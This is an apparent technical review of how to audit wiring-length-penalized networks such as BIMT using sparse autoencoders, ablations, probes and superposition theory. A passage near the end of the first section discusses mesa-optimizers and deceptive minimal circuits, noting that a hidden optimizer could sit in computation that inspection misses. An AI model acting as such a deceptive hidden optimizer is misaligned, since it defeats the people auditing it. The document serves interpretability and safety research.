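# Auditing locality-regularized neural networks with sparse autoencoders, ablations and probes

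## Wiring-length penalties and the question an audit asks

A locality-regularized neural network is trained with a wiring-length penalty, which multiplies the size of each connection's weight by the distance between the two neurons it joins, then adds up the results. Neurons in an ordinary artificial network have no location, so the designer first gives each one a place in a plane or a box. Training then pushes the network to solve its task with few strong connections, most of them short. A researcher can often draw the result as a small diagram and trace by eye how the inputs reach the outputs.

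Such diagrams appeal to researchers in mechanistic interpretability, who try to work out a trained network's algorithm from its weights and its activations (the numbers its neurons output on a given input). In a standard network, almost every neuron in one layer connects to almost every neuron in the next, so a drawing of it is a solid block of lines. An audit of a locality-regularized network tests whether the tidy drawing accurately describes what the network computes.

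### Brain-Inspired Modular Training

Liu, Gan and Tegmark proposed Brain-Inspired Modular Training (BIMT) in *Seeing Is Believing* (2023). They start from the fact that reordering the neurons within a layer, along with their connections, changes neither the network's outputs nor the usual penalties on weight size. Because of this symmetry, nothing in standard training groups related neurons together. In a brain, position matters because long axons take up energy and space and delay signals. Earlier researchers had penalized connections in evolutionary algorithms to produce tiny modular networks. Liu and colleagues applied the idea to gradient descent, the standard procedure that lowers a network's error by adjusting its weights in many small steps.

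BIMT begins by placing the neurons. All neurons in a layer share one height and spread evenly over a width $A$, and a vertical gap $y_*$ separates each layer from the next. With $x$ and $x'$ as the horizontal positions of two connected neurons, measured as fractions of the width, the length of their connection is

$$d = A\,|x - x'| + y_*$$

This is a city-block distance, across and then up. A straight-line distance would also do.

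The lengths then enter the quantity that training minimizes:

$$\ell = \ell_{\text{pred}} + \lambda\left(\sum d\,|w| + \sum y_*\,|b|\right)$$

Here $\ell_{\text{pred}}$ is the prediction loss, the first sum runs over all weights $w$, the second runs over all biases $b$ (the constants that neurons add to their inputs), and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. Liu and colleagues chose $A = 2$ and $y_* = 0.1$ in their experiments on formulas. With these values, the penalty per unit of weight, before scaling by $\lambda$, is 0.1 for a connection to the neuron directly above and about 2.1, or 21 times as much, for one that crosses the full width. With $A = 0$ every connection has the same length and the penalty reduces to plain L1 regularization, which penalizes the sum of absolute weights. L1 favours sparsity because it pushes small weights toward zero as strongly as large ones, but it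 does not take into account where the remaining connections run.

Gradient descent can shrink a long connection but cannot move a neuron to a better position, so training can stall with long connections still in place. BIMT therefore adds swaps. Every 200 steps, it scores each neuron by the total absolute weight of its incoming and outgoing connections and selects the top few in each layer (6 in the formula experiments, 30 in larger ones). For each selected neuron, it looks for the swap with another neuron in the same layer that would reduce the wiring cost most, and makes the swap if there is one. The neurons keep their connection weights when they move, so a swap changes the layout and the wiring cost but not the function the network computes. It can affect the computation only later in training, because the penalty then applies to connections of different lengths.

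In the formula experiments, $\lambda$ starts at 0.001, rises to 0.01 for the middle half of 20,000 training steps, and then falls back. The lower value at the end presumably lets the surviving weights refit.

### Why the diagrams persuade, and what they cost

One of the test problems asks a network with four inputs to compute two unrelated formulas:

$$y_1 = x_2^2 + \sin(\pi x_4), \qquad y_2 = (x_1 + x_3)^3$$

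The training data consist of random inputs and the correct outputs, with no indication that the problem splits in two. After BIMT, the drawing shows two separate networks side by side, one connecting $x_2$ and $x_4$ to $y_1$ and the other connecting $x_1$ and $x_3$ to $y_2$. BIMT can also swap input and output neurons, so the four inputs can end up grouped by the formula they belong to.

The pieces are also small enough to read. In the preprint's appendix Liu and colleagues wrote out how the network squares a number:

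$$x^2 \approx -1.33x + 1.84\,\sigma(1.53x)$$

where $\sigma(x) = x/(1+e^{-x})$ is the network's activation function, the fixed curve that each neuron applies to its summed input. The expression gives 0.98 at $x = 1$ and 0.83 at $x = -1$, where the true square is 1 in both cases. It is a rough square made from very few parts, and anyone can check it with a calculator. Few results in interpretability are so easy to see.

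Liu and colleagues draw every weight, with a thickness proportional to its size relative to the largest weight in its layer. They note that the graphs look sparse because the eye misses very thin lines, so blank areas may still contain small weights. A claim about retained connections, the weights that stay above some threshold after training, should therefore state the threshold. The drawings also vary between runs. In a network trained to add numbers and take the remainder, adding noise with a standard deviation of one millionth to the starting weights changed the wiring near the output, although the overall tree shape survived.

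The simplicity has a price in performance. Liu and colleagues compared BIMT with unpenalized training and with plain L1, averaging over five random seeds:

| Task | Measure | No penalty | L1 | BIMT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two independent formulas | loss, ×10⁻⁴ | 52 ± 10 | 79 ± 8 | 74 ± 10 |
| Three formulas sharing squared terms | loss, ×10⁻⁴ | 0.11 ± 0.04 | 0.12 ± 0.03 | 0.80 ± 0.15 |
| One formula nested in another | loss, ×10⁻⁴ | 1.2 ± 0.5 | 1.8 ± 0.4 | 13 ± 3 |
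| Separating two crescents of points | accuracy | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Addition modulo 59 | accuracy | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Composing permutations of four objects | accuracy | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Linear regression inside a small transformer | loss, ×10⁻⁴ | 0.78 ± 0.18 | 0.72 ± 0.10 | 1.8 ± 0.4 |
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | accuracy | 98.5 ± 0.2% | 98.4 ± 0.3% | 98.2 ± 0.3% |

The BIMT paper describes the drop in performance as absent or modest, which is fair for the classification tasks. On the formulas with shared and nested terms, however, the loss rises about sevenfold and elevenfold, respectively, over unpenalized training, though from a very low base. Auditors should consider that a BIMT network may be simpler partly because it computes a cruder approximation.

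The same experiments measured modularity with Newman's method, which scores how much a network's connections fall within groups of neurons rather than between them. For the two independent formulas, the score was 0.207 without a penalty, 0.512 with L1 and 0.581 with BIMT. Sparsity alone therefore accounts for roughly four fifths of the gain in the most visually striking case. Distance and swapping did more on the handwritten digits, where the scores were 0.073, 0.099 and 0.238, in the same order.

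### Three kinds of training

BIMT belongs to a small family of methods that penalize wiring length. The other main members are spatially embedded recurrent networks, in which neurons feed back into one another over time. In *Spatial embedding promotes a specific form of modularity with low entropy*, Sheeran, Ham and colleagues (2024) placed 100 such neurons on a 5 × 5 × 4 grid and compared four penalties. The simplest was L1, $\sum|W|$. The second multiplied each weight by the distance between its neurons, $\sum|W \odot D|$. The third multiplied each weight by communicability, $C$, which measures how readily a signal spreads between two neurons over all direct and indirect routes. The fourth, used in the full spatially embedded network, included both factors, $\sum|W \odot D \odot C|$.

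The full version was more modular than the L1 networks on two quite different problems, a short memory-and-choice task and the recognition of spoken digits by spiking neurons, which communicate in discrete pulses. However, it penalizes a connection not only for its length but also when many routes already link its two neurons, so comparing it only with the L1 networks does not show which factor produced an effect. Only the distance-only version isolates the wiring-length penalty.

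Later work varies the geometry. *Harnessing cortical geometry, wiring, and function as inductive biases* (2026) describes networks whose units can sit at the measured coordinates of real neurons instead of on an artificial grid. In *Space as Time Through Neuron Position Learning*, Mészáros, Knight and colleagues (2025) let neurons move during training and made each connection's delay equal to its length, so long connections can be useful even though they are penalized more. Modularity kept rising as they strengthened the distance-weighted L1 penalty, whereas under plain L1 it peaked at a weaker setting. The clustering coefficient, however, was higher without the distance penalty, so which networks count as more structured depends on the measure used.

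A different sort of training makes neighbouring units alike and puts no charge on distance. TopoLoss, from Deb, Deb and Murty (2025), in *TopoNets*, arranges the output units of a layer on a two-dimensional sheet, each carrying its own incoming weights. It makes a blurred copy of the sheet by shrinking it threefold in each direction and enlarging it again, and rewards similarity between the two. The added loss is

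$$-\operatorname{mean}_k\,\cos(S_k, B_k)$$

where $S_k$ is one layer of the sheet, $B_k$ is its blurred version, and the cosine compares the patterns of the two while ignoring their overall size. Units that sit side by side come to have similar incoming weights and so respond to similar things. The loss removes no weights, and a connection costs the same wherever it comes from. The result is a smooth map of what units respond to, with as many lines in its wiring diagram as before. Deb and colleagues trained image classifiers and language models of about 125 million parameters this way, far larger than anything in the BIMT experiments.

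The remaining case is weight sparsity without a distance term. Plain L1 is a mild form of it. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (Gao, Rajaram and colleagues, 2025) uses a strict form, training language models with all but the largest entries of each weight matrix set to zero. In the sparsest models, about one weight in a thousand is nonzero. The neurons have no positions. Because the zeros are exact, researchers don't have to choose a threshold below which a weight counts as zero, as they do with BIMT.

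Because of these differences, findings about one kind of network may not apply to another. TopoNets have dense wiring with smooth maps, while weight-sparse transformers have sparse wiring with no geometry. Results from either can suggest what to look for in a locality-regularized network, but they are not measurements of one.

### Features, neurons and the tools for testing them

A *feature* is a property of the input that the network represents and may use in later computation, such as the presence of a dog's snout in a photograph or the value of $x_2^2$ in the two-formula network. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) considered three more exact definitions and were tentative even about the one they preferred, so an auditor has to define what will count as a feature before looking for any. The paper describes features as directions in activation space, which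 has one axis per neuron. If features with directions $W_1, W_2, \ldots$ are present with strengths $x_1, x_2, \ldots$, the layer's activations are the sum $x_1W_1 + x_2W_2 + \cdots$.

When every feature direction lies along an axis, each neuron represents one feature and the wiring diagram is easy to label. A *polysemantic neuron* instead responds to several unrelated features, such as snouts and the colour red. This can happen simply because the feature directions lie at an angle to the axes, even in a layer with more neurons than features.

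A network uses *superposition* when it represents more features than it has neurons, as overlapping directions in activation space. Elhage and colleagues trained small networks to store five features in two dimensions. When each feature was absent 90% of the time, the network kept all five, with their directions pointing to the corners of a pentagon. Each active feature then produces a small false signal for some of the others, which does little harm as long as few are active at once.

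A *sparse autoencoder* (SAE) is a model trained to reconstruct a network's activations from a few entries in a large learned dictionary of directions. Its encoder turns the activations into a long list of numbers, nearly all zero, and its decoder adds up the dictionary directions, each weighted by its number. Ideally, each direction corresponds to one feature, so a neuron that mixes three features appears in three dictionary entries.

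*Ablation* means removing or replacing a unit's activation or a weight's value to see how the network's behaviour changes. The choice of replacement value affects the result. Liu and colleagues set weights to zero in their crescent classifier, while Gao and colleagues freeze a neuron at its average activation over the training data. Liu and colleagues also ablated whole modules of their modular-addition network and found that accuracy collapsed each time.

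*Activation patching* copies an activation from a run on one input into a run on another and measures the change in output. In the two-formula network, one could copy a single hidden neuron's activation from a run with $x_2 = 0.9$ into a run with $x_2 = 0.1$. If $y_1$ moves toward its value in the first run and $y_2$ does not change, that neuron carries information about $x_2$ only to $y_1$.

A *probe* is a small model, often a linear one, trained to predict a variable from a network's activations. A successful probe shows that the activations contain information about the variable, but not that the network uses it. Probing one neuron at a time can miss information encoded jointly by several neurons, as happened with the slope in BIMT's in-context regression network.

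### The audit question

A diagram of a locality-regularized network shows the connections retained at a stated threshold. An audit tests whether the computation a reader would infer from this diagram matches the one the full network uses to produce its outputs.

The diagram supports the inference most strongly when every path from $x_1$ to $y_1$ contains a weight of exactly zero, because $y_1$ then cannot depend on $x_1$. The inference is weaker when the weights are merely small, since a hundred weights of 0.01 can together move a neuron as far as one weight of 1. Deleting every weight below the threshold and comparing the outputs before and after tests faithfulness, the degree to which an extracted circuit matches what the full network computes. Liu and colleagues came close to this test in a toy regression problem, where they varied the threshold and plotted the loss against the number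 of parameters left. BIMT and distance-weighted L1 without swaps had the lowest loss for a given number of parameters.

Lines are harder to interpret than gaps, because a thick line shows that one neuron strongly influences another but not what information passes between them. For example, a single hidden neuron in the module for $y_1$ might respond to both $x_2$ and $x_4$, and the same retained connection would then help compute both the square and the sine. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) makes the general point that one weight can take part in many circuits and contribute differently to each.

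Modularity scores like those reported for BIMT are computed only from weights, so they do not show what the visible modules do. Filan, Casper and colleagues (2021), in *Clusterability in Neural Networks*, define modules as groups of neurons with strong internal and weak external connections, and state that this definition refers to neither the data nor the activations. A group can meet it without performing any recognizable function. Golechha, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025), in *Studying Cross-cluster Modularity in Neural Networks*, trained networks with a loss that rewards separate clusters and found that the circuits became smaller, but the clusters specialized in particular tasks no more than before. Their loss has no distance term, so the result suggests a possible problem with BIMT but does not establish one. A calculation may also depend jointly on several modules, none of which suffices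 alone. The penalty itself can also be the source of the modules, since ordinary training tends to miss modular solutions even when the task is modular, according to *Modular connectivity in neural networks emerges from Poisson noise-motivated regularisation* (2025).

No known published study has applied SAEs, causal ablations and probes to a single locality-regularized network and compared the results with the network's wiring diagram.

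The answer matters for safety because of a worry about learned optimization. In *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) call a trained model a mesa-optimizer if it searches for good actions under some internal objective, which may match the intended goal only on the training data. Paul Christiano (2018) had asked in *Open question: are minimal circuits daemon-free?* whether the smallest circuit that solves a problem could contain a hidden agent like this. He suspected that it could not, because if the agent has to reason its way to the conclusion that it should predict well, a smaller circuit can skip the reasoning and just predict. But pressure toward simplicity can also favor mesa-optimizers, since a general search procedure is a very compressed solution, and Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues count weight penalties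 and sparse connections among the biases toward compressed solutions. In *Are minimal circuits deceptive?*, Evan Hubinger (2019) argued that where the smallest solution to a task involves learning within the circuit, even a minimal circuit may find and run a deceptive model. BIMT produces circuits with short wiring, not minimal ones. Its diagrams could help with safety mainly by giving people something to inspect, but if part of the computation runs outside the visible structure, a hidden optimizer could be in the part that nobody inspects.

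## How a few connections can carry mixed or distributed computation

A wiring diagram with few connections can be misleading in four ways. Some weights may be too small to appear in it. A neuron may be polysemantic, meaning it responds to several unrelated features. A group of neurons may compute more functions than it has neurons by working on overlapping features. Finally, a computation that appears to happen in one module may need several. Redrawing the diagram at a lower threshold reveals small weights but doesn't show whether a neuron is polysemantic, so an audit needs a separate test for each problem.

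### Weights too thin to see

The BIMT diagrams scale line thickness to the largest weight in each layer. A weight of 0.3 therefore gets a line 60% as thick as the thickest one in a layer whose largest weight is 0.5, but only 3% as thick in a layer whose largest weight is 10, even though it may be enough to change the output there.

An auditor can test thin weights with the faithfulness test described earlier, which deletes every weight below the threshold. The auditor should compare the outputs before and after deletion for each input, because average loss, which Liu and colleagues plotted, can stay low despite large errors on rare inputs.

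Liu and colleagues removed the weights visible in the drawing of their crescent classifier one at a time, and every removal caused some wrong classifications. So the network needs all of those weights, but it might also need some that the drawing doesn't show.

This test should come first. If deleting the thin weights hardly changes the outputs, the remaining tests can run on the pruned network, which then matches its diagram. If the outputs change, the diagram is incomplete, and better labels on the visible neurons will not fix it.

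### Polysemantic neurons

Suppose a layer has two neurons and two features, with one feature on each neuron. Rotating both feature directions by 45 degrees makes each neuron respond to both features, but the directions stay at right angles, and rotating them back recovers both values exactly. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses this example to distinguish polysemantic neurons from superposition. The rotated layer contains no superposition, but its diagram is harder to label because each neuron needs two names.

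To find polysemantic neurons, an auditor can vary one feature at a time and record which neurons respond. Whether the layer also uses superposition depends on the angles between the feature directions. Ivanov, Oozeer and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Superposition*, build on a score from the original toy-model work, which estimates how much of a dimension each feature has to itself:

$$D_i = \frac{\|W_i\|^4}{\sum_j (W_i \cdot W_j)^2}$$

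Here $W_i$ is the direction of feature $i$, and the sum runs over all features, including $i$. A feature at right angles to all the others scores 1, even if the neurons are polysemantic. Two features of equal length that point in opposite directions score 1/2 each, and five features arranged as a pentagon score 2/5 each. The formula requires the feature directions, so it works best on tasks where the researcher chose the features.

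Features can score low because they are related, as well as because unrelated features share space. Ivanov and colleagues distinguish incidental interference, where features share dimensions because they rarely occur together, from structural interference, where the sharing reflects a real relationship, such as the cyclic order of the days of the week. BIMT's modular-addition network probably contains the structural kind. In two of its three modules, the learned codes for the numbers 0 to 58 form a circle in a plane. If an auditor treats each number as a feature and the circle is evenly spaced, every feature scores 2/59, or about 0.03. But the circular arrangement plausibly lets the network add with wraparound, and an auditor who tried to split it into 59 separate features would lose that explanation of how the network adds.

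### Computation in superposition

Storing overlapping features is easier than calculating with them. Elhage and colleagues trained a network with fewer hidden neurons than input features to output the absolute value of each feature, where most features were zero on any given input. A separate circuit for each feature would need two neurons, one for positive values and one for negative values, but the trained network shared neurons between features. In one arrangement it used, described by Shi and colleagues, a feature wrongly excites an unrelated output, a second neuron pushes that output down when this happens, and the output unit's ReLU (an activation function that replaces negative values with zero) removes what is left. In a diagram this would look like an ordinary small module with crossing lines. Other small networks have also learned to compute in superposition, including one that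 Shi and colleagues review, which was trained on the fourth power of the error.

Superposition affects a network's errors in a way that rotating a layer does not. Overlapping features interfere with each other only when they are active together, so a network with superposition should do well on inputs with one active feature and worse on inputs with several.

The auditor can also test what the layer does with its features by replacing the activation function of the shared neurons with a straight line fitted to it. The outputs should barely change if the layer only carries features along, but they should be wrong if it computes something nonlinear, such as an absolute value or a logical AND.

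A probe cannot replace this check. Shi and colleagues discuss a proof by Hänni and colleagues that suitable random, untrained one-layer networks, if wide enough, allow a linear readout of the AND of every pair of input features. A readable AND therefore does not even show that training produced it. The auditor has to change the input features and check that the output responds as the proposed function predicts.

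### One calculation split across modules

The modular-addition network is also the clearest published example of a BIMT diagram whose modules do not work alone. The diagram looks like a tree with three roots, A, B and C. The network's accuracy falls from 100% to 15.25% without A, 29.33% without B, and 33.67% without C. Random guessing among 59 answers would score about 1.7%, so any two modules still carry useful information, but the network needs all three to get close to 100%.

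Liu and colleagues compare this to majority voting. The comparison seems too generous, because if one of three mostly reliable voters were removed, the other two would still usually reach the right answer. The figures better fit three modules that each supply partial evidence, which the output layer adds up. The three parallel modules are therefore not independent solutions.

The test is to run the network with every combination of modules switched on or off, which takes eight runs for three modules. If the modules are independent, removing one damages only its own output. If they are redundant, removing one does little harm but removing two or more does a lot. If the computation is distributed, removing any one of them spoils the shared result. Testing modules only one at a time can miss redundancy, because each redundant module would appear unimportant.

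A computation can also be split across individual neurons. BIMT's in-context regression transformer has to infer a slope from one example and apply it to a new input. Liu and colleagues found that two pairs of neurons in its last block, 8 with 9 and 11 with 19, encode the slope jointly and nonlinearly. The diagram makes the active neurons easy to find but does not show that they have to be read in pairs.

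### How sparsity pushes both ways

An L1 penalty favours features that line up with single neurons. A feature that reaches one neuron through a weight of 1 adds 1 to the penalty. The same feature spread over two neurons at 45 degrees needs two weights of about 0.71 to carry an equally strong signal, and these together add about 1.41. Elhage and colleagues call a layer's axes *privileged* when something in the design encourages features to align with them, and they describe superposition as the opposing force.

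The BIMT experiments contain some evidence that learned codes can align with the neuron axes. In earlier work on modular addition, researchers had to process the codes mathematically before the circles appeared. In the BIMT network, the circles already lay along these axes, and Liu and colleagues tentatively attribute this to the L1 penalty on the codes.

*Engineering Monosemanticity in Toy Models* (2022) reports that an L1 penalty on activations, rather than weights, left more polysemantic neurons when it was too weak and hurt task performance when it was too strong. A wiring-length penalty may involve a similar trade-off, although it affects activations only indirectly.

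Sparsity can also create polysemantic neurons. *What Causes Polysemanticity?* (Lecomte et al., 2024) showed that this happens even when there are enough neurons for every feature to have its own, and called it incidental polysemanticity. At the start of training, each feature is by chance slightly better aligned with one neuron than with the rest. Gradient descent strengthens each weight roughly in proportion to its size, while L1 regularization shrinks all weights by the same amount. Large weights therefore grow, small ones vanish, and the feature ends up on the neuron it was best aligned with at the start. If two features start out best aligned with the same neuron, both may stay on it.

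With $n$ features and $h$ neurons, two given features share a leading neuron with probability $1/h$, so about $n^2/2h$ of the roughly $n^2/2$ pairs collide. In roughly half of these collisions, the two weights have the same sign, so the features interfere with each other and one eventually loses its weight on that neuron. In the other half, the signs are opposite, the output ReLUs suppress the interference, and the neuron remains polysemantic. The expected number of polysemantic neurons is therefore about $n^2/4h$. For 256 features, the estimate is 64 with 256 neurons and still 4 with 4,096, and toy experiments over this range matched it fairly well.

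The toy model penalizes activations, but each training input contains a single feature at full strength, so the activations equal that feature's weights and the penalty amounts to L1 on those weights. The result is therefore relevant to BIMT. Swapping would not separate the two features, because it moves a neuron together with all its connections. However, the toy data never contain two features at once, so sharing a neuron adds no prediction error. If the features often occurred together, the prediction loss would favor separate neurons. The BIMT experiments did not count incidental polysemantic neurons, so they don't show how common such neurons are in locality-regularized networks.

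At a more basic level, superposition also lets a small layer store more when features are rare. *Effects of sparsity and superposition on loss in simple autoencoders* (Basu Roy Chowdhury and Weiner, 2026) analyses a layer of $d$ units that compresses and then reconstructs a much larger number of features, each active with probability $p$. Compared with always outputting zero, the layer can reduce the squared error by an amount proportional to $pd$ at best without overlap, and at least proportional to $\min(pd^3, dp^{1/3})$ with overlap and a cubic activation function. Over most of the range of $p$, the guaranteed advantage of overlap therefore scales as $p^{-2/3}$, so making the features ten times rarer multiplies it by about 4.6. The model has no penalty on weights and covers only storage.

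The number of neurons sharing the surviving weights also matters. *Expand Neurons, Not Parameters* (Kong, Subramanian and colleagues, 2025) splits each hidden neuron of a trained network into several, gives each part a separate share of the inputs, and prunes the smallest weights to keep the number of nonzero weights constant. In one example, the network had to detect whether all four inputs were on in any of eight groups. Its accuracy was 78.7% with 8 hidden neurons. With 16 neurons and the same number of nonzero weights, accuracy rose to 99.4% when the split followed the groups and to 88.7% when it was random. Kong and colleagues estimate that randomly splitting each neuron in two cuts the expected collisions between groups of four to about 1/128 of the original number.

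Those networks have weight sparsity but no distance term. By contrast, BIMT tends to leave few neurons active. Its crescent classifier ended with six useful hidden neurons, and its network for composing permutations used nine active neurons in the layer that encodes the inputs. Having few neurons makes the drawings readable, but it also leaves fewer neurons to represent the features. An audit should report the number of active neurons along with the number of retained connections.

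### How much computation a few weights can hold

There is a limit to what a sparse network can hide. Adler and Shavit (2024), in *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*, studied networks that calculate $m$ logical functions at once, such as the ANDs of $m$ chosen pairs of inputs. They proved that computing them in superposition requires at least

$$\Omega(m \log m)\ \text{bits of parameters} \quad\text{and}\quad \Omega\!\left(\sqrt{m \log m}\right)\ \text{neurons}$$

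where $\Omega$ means "at least proportional to, for large $m$".

The proof works by counting functions. Suppose one network design can produce any list of $m$ ANDs by changing only its parameters. Reordering the ANDs gives a different function, so the design must cover at least $m!$ functions. Each function needs its own parameter setting, and labelling $m!$ settings takes $\log_2(m!)$ bits, which is about $m \log_2 m$. To extend the argument to networks that make some mistakes, Adler and Shavit choose functions that differ on enough inputs to remain distinguishable.

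The bound on neurons needs further assumptions. If a network has a fixed number of layers, each with an $n \times n$ weight matrix and a fixed number of bits per weight, its weights hold a number of bits proportional to $n^2$. Computing $m$ functions therefore requires $n$ to be at least proportional to $\sqrt{m \log m}$, and $n$ neurons can compute at most $O(n^2/\log n)$ functions. Representing $m$ features takes as few as $O(\log m)$ neurons, exponentially fewer than computing $m$ functions does.

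For a network with few retained connections, the bound on bits matters more than the one on neurons. Suppose an auditor deletes all but 100 of a layer's 10,000 possible connections. Specifying which 100 remain takes about 800 bits, and storing each weight to 8 bits takes another 800. With 1,600 bits, the layer cannot represent every ordering of more than about 245 outputs. A diagram with 100 lines might therefore hide a few functions per line, but not thousands of unrelated ones. This holds only if the small weights are actually deleted, since ten thousand small weights also hold information.

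As Shi and colleagues point out, the bound applies to a design that must be able to compute every function in a large family, and a single regular function may need far fewer resources. For example, Hänni and colleagues showed how to compute the ANDs of all pairs of $d$ inputs with a layer whose width grows roughly as $\sqrt{d}$, whereas the bound for arbitrary ordered lists of that many ANDs grows at least as fast as $d$. Modular addition is also a single regular function, so the bound does not limit what BIMT's small network could be doing. Adler and Shavit list other restrictions, notably that their results cover Boolean functions and assume few features are active at a time.

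Adler and Shavit's construction also suggests that a wiring penalty may discourage computation in superposition. A direct circuit for one AND can use a single neuron, $\text{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2 - 1)$, with two incoming weights, a bias and one outgoing weight. For $m$ ANDs, that makes $m$ neurons and $4m$ parameters. Their construction uses fewer neurons, $O(\sqrt{m}\log m)$, but more parameters, $O(m \log^2 m)$. A wiring-length penalty applies only to weights, so when a layer has neurons to spare, the direct circuit should usually have the lower penalty, though someone may yet find a shared circuit that uses fewer weights.

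Most toy models of superposition have few neurons and ample parameters, whereas a wiring penalty makes connections scarce. *Compressed Computation* (2025) studies a small network of this kind that calculates many ANDs, and notes that the network does not approach Adler and Shavit's limits. Results from such models may therefore overstate how much superposition to expect under a wiring penalty.

### A worked example: two features on one chain

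When features are carried over many layers, however, the penalty can reward sharing. The example below is an invented calculation using the BIMT penalty, not a measurement on a trained network.

A network with $L$ layers of weights has to reproduce its two input features, $x_1$ and $x_2$, at its two outputs. Each feature is active with probability $p$, independently of the other. When active, it takes a random value between 0 and 1, and otherwise it is 0. Every unit after the inputs is a ReLU, including the outputs.

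The obvious design gives each feature its own vertical chain of weights equal to 1. Every weight has length $y_*$, so the total penalty for the two chains is $2Ly_*$.

The alternative merges them. The first hidden neuron computes $s = 1 + x_1 - x_2$, which is never negative, so the following ReLUs pass it along unchanged. The last layer recovers the features as $\text{ReLU}(s - 1)$ and $\text{ReLU}(1 - s)$. If the two columns are a fraction $\Delta$ of the width apart, the costs are:

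- entering the chain, two weights and a bias: $3y_* + A\Delta$
- travelling along it, $L - 2$ weights: $(L-2)y_*$
- leaving it, two weights and two biases: $4y_* + A\Delta$

The total is $(L+5)y_* + 2A\Delta$. Liu and colleagues used $A = 2$ and $y_* = 0.5$ for modular addition. With these values and $\Delta = 0.1$, the costs before multiplying by $\lambda$ are:

| Weight layers, $L$ | Separate chains | Shared chain |
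|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.0 | 3.9 |
| 5 | 5.0 | 5.4 |
| 6 | 6.0 | 5.9 |
| 10 | 10.0 | 7.9 |
| 20 | 20.0 | 12.9 |

Sharing costs more up to five layers and less from six onward. At ten layers it saves 2.1.

The shared chain makes no error when at most one feature is active. When both are active, each output is too low by the smaller of the two values, so inputs of 1.0 and 0.8 produce outputs of 0.2 and 0. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses the same values and opposed directions to show how a sparse autoencoder can shrink features. Both features are active with probability $p^2$. In that case the two squared errors add up to 1/3 on average, so the expected total squared error is $p^2/3$.

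With $\lambda = 0.001$, the weakest setting in the BIMT experiments, sharing reduces the wiring penalty at ten layers by 0.0021. Sharing beats separate chains when $p^2/3$ is smaller than this, or $p$ is below about 0.08. (If the loss averages over the two outputs instead of adding them, the limit is about 0.11.) When $p$ is below about 0.012, the features are so rare that the loss is lowest if the network drops both and avoids the wiring penalty entirely.

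Rescaling the weights without changing the function can only increase the advantage of sharing. The separate chains already have the lowest possible penalty, because weights that must multiply to 1 have the smallest sum when all of them equal 1. With the best choice of weights, the shared chain's penalty at ten layers falls from 7.9 to about 7.2, and sharing has the lower penalty from five layers instead of six.

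The distance term has more effect on which features share a chain than on whether features share at all. Sharing lowers the penalty when $L > 5 + 2A\Delta/y_*$. With plain L1, where $A = 0$, this also happens from six layers up. With the distance term, columns half the width apart need at least ten layers. The penalty thus favours sharing between neighbours, and BIMT's swaps can make distant features neighbours if their inputs and outputs are free to move.

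In a diagram, the shared chain would look like two lines that merge into one trunk and split again near the top. A reader would probably conclude that the network computes something from $x_1$ and $x_2$ together, when it only copies each of them. Ablating the trunk would destroy both outputs and seem to confirm the mistake. The error pattern reveals the sharing, since the outputs are wrong only when both features are active. The straight-line check then shows that the trunk stores the features without computing anything from them, because its ReLUs never receive a negative value. A linear probe on the trunk would recover the features poorly. Shi and colleagues show that, for the same code with features that are either on or off, the best linear readout explains only half of each feature's variance, however rare the features are. A ReLU readout explains a share of $1 - p/(1-p)$, or about 91%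 at $p = 0.08$.

The published BIMT networks are mostly too shallow for this kind of sharing to be worthwhile. The modular-addition network has three layers of weights, and the digit classifiers have two to four, so their tidy diagrams are weak evidence of what the same penalty would produce in a network with ten or twenty layers.

Skip connections would change the result, because in a transformer they add a layer's input directly to its output, with no trainable weight. Liu and colleagues penalize only the trainable parameters, so a feature can travel along a skip connection without adding to the penalty, and merging it with another feature would not reduce the penalty for carrying them. Any pressure to merge features would then have to come from elsewhere, such as the limited number of dimensions in the skip connections, or the penalty on the weights that write features to them and read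 features from them.

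## What sparse autoencoders can and cannot show in these networks

Auditors usually use sparse autoencoders (SAEs) to separate the features when a neuron in a tidy network diagram responds to several. But researchers designed SAEs for language models, whose layers have hundreds or thousands of neurons and whose inputs are practically unlimited. A BIMT layer may have six working neurons and a few thousand possible inputs. Published tests of SAEs cover language models, toy models and topographic vision transformers, but apparently no locality-regularized network, so we can only infer from them how SAEs would work on BIMT.

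### From activations to a dictionary

Let $x$ be the activations of a layer with $N$ neurons on one input, $z$ the encoder's longer list of $D$ numbers, and $\hat{x}$ the decoder's reconstruction:

$$z = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{dec}}$$

Each column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is one dictionary direction, and $z_i$ is the strength of direction $i$ on this input. Something has to keep most of $z$ at zero. The older method uses a ReLU for $\sigma$ and adds an L1 penalty to the reconstruction error:

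$$\mathcal{L} = \|x - \hat{x}\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i |z_i|$$

The newer method, TopK, keeps the $k$ largest entries of $z$ and sets the others to zero, so it doesn't need the penalty. Lee, Davies and colleagues (2025) note in *Evaluating and Designing Sparse Autoencoders by Approximating Quasi-Orthogonality* that theory gives little guidance on choosing $k$.

Because the L1 penalty increases with feature strength, it makes every strength read from the SAE too small. In *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026), refitting the strengths of an L1-trained SAE raised them by 22.5% and closed 91.2% of its reconstruction gap, while refitting changed TopK strengths by only 0.05%.

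### What an SAE should find in a simple layer

Call a neuron live if its activation changes noticeably from input to input. An ideal SAE would then give these results:

| Layer | Dictionary directions | Features needed |
|---|---|---|
| One feature per neuron | Each along a single neuron | As many as live neurons |
| Rotated features | Spread over several neurons, at right angles | As many as live neurons |
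| Superposition | Overlapping, usually spread over several neurons | More than live neurons |

For a direction with components $d_1, \ldots, d_N$, the number of neurons it effectively covers is

$$\frac{\left(\sum_j d_j^2\right)^2}{\sum_j d_j^4}$$

This measure equals 1 for a direction along one neuron and 2 for a direction at 45 degrees between two. Since an L1 weight penalty favours features that line up with neurons, most directions in a BIMT layer should score near 1. Higher scores would suggest that the labels on the diagram need revising.

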